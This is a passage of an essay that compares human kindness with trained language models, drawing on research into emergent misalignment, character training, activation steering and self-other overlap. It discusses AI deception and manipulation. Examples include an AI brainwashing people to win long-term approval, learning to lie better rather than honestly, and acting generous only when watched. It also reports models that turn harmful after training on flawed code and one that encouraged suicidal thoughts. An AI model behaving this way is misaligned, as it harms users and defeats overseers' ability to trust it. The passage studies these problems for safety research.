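Byrnes considers a slower version of this problem, in which an AI that respects social norms gradually shifts them until people accept forced bliss. He answers that an AI that cared about those norms would notice what it was doing and object. Human customs drift partly because nobody is in charge of them, but a single powerful AI could plan ahead. This is a reason for hope, but it assumes the AI would care enough about the norms to resist a strong pull against them.

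Sympathy can also go to the wrong recipients. If the detectors miss some people, the AI will be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. If the detectors respond too readily, the AI may spend resources on making teddy bears happy. Byrnes would tune the detectors to respond to humans but not to animals, and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well. This would leave animals with little protection wherever treating them well was expensive.

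### Flattery and getting caught

Approval Reward has its own dangers. Suppose people ask an AI for a plan to keep future AI safe. If it wants them pleased with the answer straight away, it will offer whichever plan sounds best, but if it wants them pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control and brainwash them.

Punishing dishonesty doesn't solve this, because the programmers can only penalise the lies they detect. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, so the AI may learn to lie better.

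Byrnes thinks human social drives partly avoid this trap because they respond to thoughts as well as to visible behaviour. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers his wife a small bubble tea if he agrees to let it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse, because believing that the aliens had suffered would itself be unpleasant. An AI would likewise need a reward that depended on its own beliefs about people's feelings. Building that reward would require finding the AI's concepts of emotions and labelling them correctly.

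### Ideas that change their meaning

Even correct labels may not stay correct. New technology will eventually create cases that the labels get wrong, such as an implant that makes miserable people smile. If the programmers keep updating the AI's reactions with new examples of happy and unhappy people, the AI will learn to fit the labels more and more closely, including their mistakes.

The programmers could instead set the learning rate for these reactions to zero after a while. But the AI would go on learning about the world, and the old reactions might lose their meaning. For example, it might come to track people's health through medical data and rarely think about faces, so a reaction tied to sad faces would hardly ever occur.

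Byrnes finds both options unappealing but mostly favours continuing to update, because that is what humans do. He hopes the AI would look ahead and protect the values that mattered to it. His preferred plan also postpones part of the problem, because the AI would discuss new technologies with people before anyone used them. He concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could change the AI's ideas just as much.

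### Would human kindness survive in a machine?

One commenter on Berg's proposal objects that people become trustworthy through decades of caring for others, being cared for and being judged, which would be very hard to reproduce. Berg replies that young children and even chimpanzees help others without decades of training. He thinks experience fine-tunes algorithms that were there from the start. The commenter answers that a child's helpfulness falls far short of the judgement we would want in a powerful AI.

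The two Iowa adults with early prefrontal damage suggest that both sides are partly right. If they were born with a normal drive to care about others, that drive and a stable home were not enough to produce concern without a learning system that could use them. Copying the drive into an AI might fail in the same way if the AI learned very differently from a human.

Another commenter asks whether people stay kind only because they live among others of roughly equal power. Berg acknowledges he hasn't thought much about this. He argues elsewhere in the proposal that intelligence and values are independent, and that smarter people are about as prosocial as anyone else. But smart people still need others and can be punished, so we can't infer from their behavior what an AI far more powerful than everyone else would do.

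Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether an AI's pride could survive a huge imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and ashamed, and an AI that could never be caught would have no such worry. But he readily disagrees with people in public when he thinks he is right, even if they will think less of him. People also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. He concludes that some kinds of pride could survive, but only if the AI developed in the right way.

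Healthy people in the handle-squeezing experiment were willing to work for an anonymous stranger, which modestly supports Byrnes's view. But a few seconds of effort in front of researchers is weak evidence of what people would do with unchecked power.

Charlie Steiner, who commented on Berg's earlier essay, also worried that human morality may depend partly on our mental limits, so a design that was trustworthy at a human level might not remain so with ten times the resources. Byrnes replied that he didn't see why more memory or time to reflect would make a decent person malicious.

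### Can a designer leave out the bad parts?

People are also jealous, vain and cruel. Berg first replies that designers could copy altruism and leave out envy, but he suspects it won't be that simple, because an AI that truly loved its neighbour might also hate whoever killed that neighbour. He puts more weight on people's ability to criticise their own values, which he thinks may be the most important ability to copy. But a person can see that a feeling is wrong and still act on it.

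Byrnes suggests, more specifically, that a programmer could keep f, the friend-or-enemy factor in his formula, positive, because spite appears when f is negative. The AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in his circuit, an observer recognises other people's feelings partly through its own. An AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, so it might need to feel a little, perhaps only during training.

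People born unable to feel pain recognised pain in faces but underestimated injuries when the victim showed no reaction. Similarly, an AI without spite might notice an angry face but miss a quiet plan for revenge. Byrnes doesn't make this comparison.

### Lessons from patients for the design

The comparisons with patients that follow are the author's, not Berg's or Byrnes's.

Williams syndrome suggests a risk in the small reward for paying attention to people. People with the syndrome seem to be strongly drawn to others, but about as generous as anyone else and poor at judging whom to trust. An AI with a strong reward for attention to people might keep its users talking for hours without caring whether the conversation did them any good. It would also need some other way of learning whom to trust.

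The research on oxytocin doesn't support the idea that kindness has a single mechanism that a designer could copy and strengthen. A reward for other people's welfare might still work in an AI, because a programmer could deliver it at exactly the right moment, which isn't possible with oxytocin from a nasal spray.

Strengthening even a well-timed reward could backfire. If a person's suffering were too unpleasant for an AI, avoiding that person might be easier than helping. Byrnes has compared other people's distress to litter in a park. He might pick up a single piece, but if litter covered the ground, he would go to another part of the park.

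Patients with vmPFC damage show why it wouldn't be enough to ask such an AI whether it cared. Most of those who overheard the grieving man wrote sympathetically about him but didn't offer him more money. A better test would let the AI give up some of its own reward to help someone who could do nothing in return. Even then, an AI that wanted its designers' approval would have a reason to be generous whenever it suspected they were watching.

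## If concern for others can be learned, do trained language models have it?

A language model begins with no drives. Its developers train it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. If the general-learning account is right, good examples and feedback might be enough to teach a model to value people's welfare, and what it learned could carry over to situations its training never covered.

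Millidge is cautiously hopeful in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. He expects future AI to learn almost entirely from human text, so it may come to represent human experience similarly enough to its own that the value it places on its own experience extends to people's. But he also has doubts, because a program running in a data centre has nothing like a human body.

### Kindness by imitation

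A language model could also behave kindly because it copies people. The people who wrote its training text cared about one another, for whatever reason, and this affected what they wrote. A model that predicts their words well will produce considerate replies, just as it will reply like a pirate if the text so far is about pirates. So a kind model is no evidence that humans learn concern without an inborn drive, because that drive may have shaped the text the model learned from.

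There is some direct evidence of copying. A model's internal activity as it processes text is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look in it for a *direction*, a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with some trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity while three models played 275 characters and while they answered as ordinary assistants. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave a direction for being the assistant.

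The researchers then added this direction to two models that had been trained only to predict words. When continuing the phrase "My job is to", the models described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and religious callings less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's character comes mainly from helpful human characters the models had already learned from their training text.

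Byrnes's argument that unrewarded values fade also applies to copied kindness. The kindness doesn't fade while people use a model, because developers normally leave the model's internal settings unchanged during use. But if developers resume training and reward only, for example, finished software, nothing sustains the kindness.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers shape the assistant's character deliberately. Anthropic uses written principles to guide training, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a list of desired behaviours called the Model Spec. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, who built an open version of this kind of training, report in *Open Character Training* (2025) that neither company has disclosed its full method.

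The researchers first write roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A teacher model reads the statements and answers questions in the character they describe, while the model in training answers the same questions without seeing the statements. Training then makes this model favour the teacher's answers over its own. Finally, the model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and trains on those too.

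Maiya and colleagues trained three small models to take on each of 11 characters, including a loving one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. To measure the effect without asking the models to describe themselves, they had each model adopt one of two traits without naming it, then asked another model to identify the trait. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the models had ended up with much the same character. Their scores on ordinary tests of ability hardly changed.

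This is good evidence that training can change a model's default manner, but much weaker evidence that the model is concerned for others. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring and sarcastic versions both declined to help, one gently and the other with a joke. The same procedure can make a model malicious as readily as loving, depending on which trait somebody wrote down for it to learn.

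A trained character can also give way under fairly light pressure. Lu and colleagues found that their three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of dangerous questions asked plainly, but to 65–89% when the prompt first told them to be someone like a violent eco-extremist. In some long conversations, models drifted away from the assistant's usual pattern of activity without such a prompt when a simulated user talked about emotional problems, and one ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be steadier.

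### When a narrow lesson spreads

The experiments closest to the brain-damage studies start with a well-behaved model and make it worse. In 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

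*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the same flawed code, but its users had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Neither became broadly harmful, so neither coding practice nor flawed code by itself did the damage. The damage seems to have come from the kind of character who would slip flawed code to someone who trusted them.

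*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) supports that reading. Training models on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects produced the same effect, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The effect appeared even in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. It also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model only by giving wrong answers a higher score. Some of these models called themselves a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

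The researchers found a component inside GPT-4o that was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model harmful, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. This suggests that the retraining brought out a nastier character the model could already play, rather than removing its concern for others.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When they trained 12 open models on flawed code, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more harmful in both runs.

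### Is the change selective?

A model that has become confused may give dangerous advice without having changed in any other way, much as a patient with general decline may stop helping. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested for this. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training, and separately tested science knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. For each behaviour, they calculated

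shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, half of the possible increase. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts had shifts near zero. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the eight models.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
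|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral, the worst affected, is a poor example of selective change because it also lost ability and often stopped making sense. Llama is a better example, though it also became less coherent. The clearest example is Gemma-4-31B, which became much more deceptive but hardly changed otherwise. However, the models already counted as deceptive on 46–70% of the relevant items before this training, so the test may be measuring something milder than "deceptive" suggests. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the training method didn't reach much of its unusual architecture.

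Harmfulness also has more than one dimension. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of retrained models that scored the same on the eight original questions. In 68% of pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Small patient studies had a similar problem when they averaged results across people with injuries in different places.

Timing also helps separate skill from conduct. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was no more harmful than a model trained on secure code. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came from step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. The average was also 93% across the seven runs that produced harmful models. The models mostly became harmful after learning the task, so learning to write flawed code doesn't by itself make a model harmful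 elsewhere.

All this makes one part of the general-learning account more believable, namely that learning can turn a narrow lesson into a broad disposition without a circuit built for the purpose. But the models had already been trained on far more stories about good and bad people than a toddler who helps someone pick up a dropped peg has ever heard.

### How far does it reverse?

A little further training can reverse much of the change, but not all of it. After GPT-4o had been trained on flawed code, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of harmful answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels even after several times as much training.

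Part of the apparent ease may come from the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice then seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, both the rapid recovery and the resistance to the second round largely disappeared.

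A model that seems to have recovered may also give harmful answers again when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% flawed code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

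More good training still helps. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on flawed code gave harmful answers only 0.41% of the time with the code-like prompt. That rate is very low, but it is still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Brain-damaged patients are hard to assess for a similar reason, since they often do well on a questionnaire in the clinic and badly at home.

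### Turning generosity up and down

Researchers can also change how much a model gives without retraining it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide money in the dictator game. It gave away 46% on average, compared with the 28% typical of people. Telling it to be "generous" raised this to 49%, and telling it to be "selfish" lowered it to 22%.

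The researchers compared the model's activity under these two words and picked out the 2,048 internal components, about 0.02% of the total, that best separated them. They then swapped in activity values from the selfish condition while the model answered as a generous player. Swapping the 328 components most active in step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping 328 others from the list reduced it by only 0.6 points.

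They also combined the differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity with neither word in the prompt. This changed the model's behavior even in games they hadn't used to find the direction. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when they pushed it towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed it the other way. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the intervention doesn't simply produce larger numbers. But three puzzles are a very weak test of whether the model keeps its abilities.

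It is also doubtful that the direction represents altruism. In the ultimatum game, pushing the model towards generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept, whereas someone who cared only about the other player would accept less. A preference for even splits explains both results, and the components linked to fairness tended to promote words like "split" and "equal".

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived their altruism direction from a more general source, answers to 50 moral dilemmas. Adding it to Qwen 2.5-7B raised giving in the dictator game from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55. Giving went up again when they subtracted a lot of it, although subtraction should have made the model stingier. Altruism and selfishness may therefore not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model.

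Sun and Zhang's most useful result for comparing models with patients is that a model's words and choices can differ. When they strengthened a direction for forgiveness, the model's responses sounded more forgiving, and another model rated them that way. But in a trust game with a partner who had cheated before, the model sent less money, and its output described small sums as a careful way to rebuild confidence. Sun and Zhang also found that the direction for being altruistic was partly separate from the one for expecting altruism from others. In studies of people with vmPFC damage or given oxytocin, it is hard to tell whether players had become kinder or just less worried about betrayal. In a model, researchers can at least adjust altruism and the expectation of it separately.

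*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that these interventions strengthen a trait most when the push is moderate, while answers become steadily less coherent and relevant as the push increases. Lu and colleagues avoided much of this loss of quality by intervening only when activity along their assistant direction fell below a floor, and then raising it just to the floor. This cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering scores on tests that included emotional understanding. They selected the best of many settings partly on the basis of this result, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

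Restoring one good trait in a language model doesn't restore them all. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave harmful answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty raised its honesty score from 46% to 79%, higher than before that training, but 24% of its answers were still harmful.

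### Bringing self and other together

If Millidge is right about where concern comes from, engineers could try to make a model represent others more as it represents itself. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method. The researchers gave a model one prompt about itself and a similar one about someone else, measured how much its internal activity differed between the two, and adjusted the model to reduce that difference. They did this five times with each of three models and tested every version on 250 examples of a scenario in which it could deceive someone.

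Even if this training makes a model deceive people less often, the reason may have nothing to do with caring. To deceive someone, a model has to track what that person doesn't know. If the training makes the model worse at distinguishing its own information from the other person's, it will be worse at lying, but also at explaining things to beginners and noticing when a user has misunderstood. A fair test would include false-belief tasks, like those that people with Williams syndrome often find difficult, to check whether the model can still make this distinction.

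Byrnes's objection to spillover, from *Against empathy-by-default*, applies here too, since an overlap in ideas needn't produce any motive. Overlap that engineers have trained into a model might also disappear if later training rewards the model for telling people apart. Retesting the same models after unrelated training would settle that.

### Where the likeness to brain damage breaks down

Training a model on bad examples differs from brain injury because it adds something rather than taking something away. A model that has learned to slip flawed code to its users is more like someone who has fallen into bad company than someone who has had a stroke. Removing a component from a model would be a closer match to injury, but the experiments on giving mostly raised or lowered activity or swapped one pattern for another. A single word in the prompt had much the same effect, whereas telling Gage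 to be considerate could not have undone his injury.

In other ways, models are better subjects than patients with brain damage. Researchers can test the same model before and after a change, whereas almost nobody measured the vmPFC patients' generosity before they were injured. Researchers can also repeat the change as often as they like and make a harmless change to an identical copy as a control.

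Language models are especially useful for showing that a localised trait can be learned. A tiny fraction of Llama's components has a large influence on how much it gives, and this influence is learned, because training produced everything in the model beyond its basic design. The visual word form area already showed that a localised ability could be learned in the case of reading, and Llama shows it for generosity itself. The models can't show that learning also localised generosity in the brain.

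The most serious difference is that the model has nothing at stake in these games, since it never had the $55 it "gives away". *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also reports that slight changes in a prompt's wording significantly affect models' decisions, which makes any single figure for a model's generosity hard to trust. So trained language models have a considerate manner and a broad, adjustable tendency to choose fair or generous options in hypothetical choices, but none of these experiments shows that they have the kind of prosocial motivation that the handle-squeezing task measured in people.

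Training could supply the missing stake. Researchers could reward a model for finishing a task within a limited number of steps and let it spend some of those steps helping another user, which would lower its score. The model would probably help at first, because it has copied that behavior. If the helping then faded over many rounds, as Byrnes's argument predicts, that would mean the copied kindness needed something to sustain it. If the helping lasted for thousands of rounds despite always lowering the score, that would be the best evidence yet for the general-learning account's claim that concern can last without a drive, at least in a machine.
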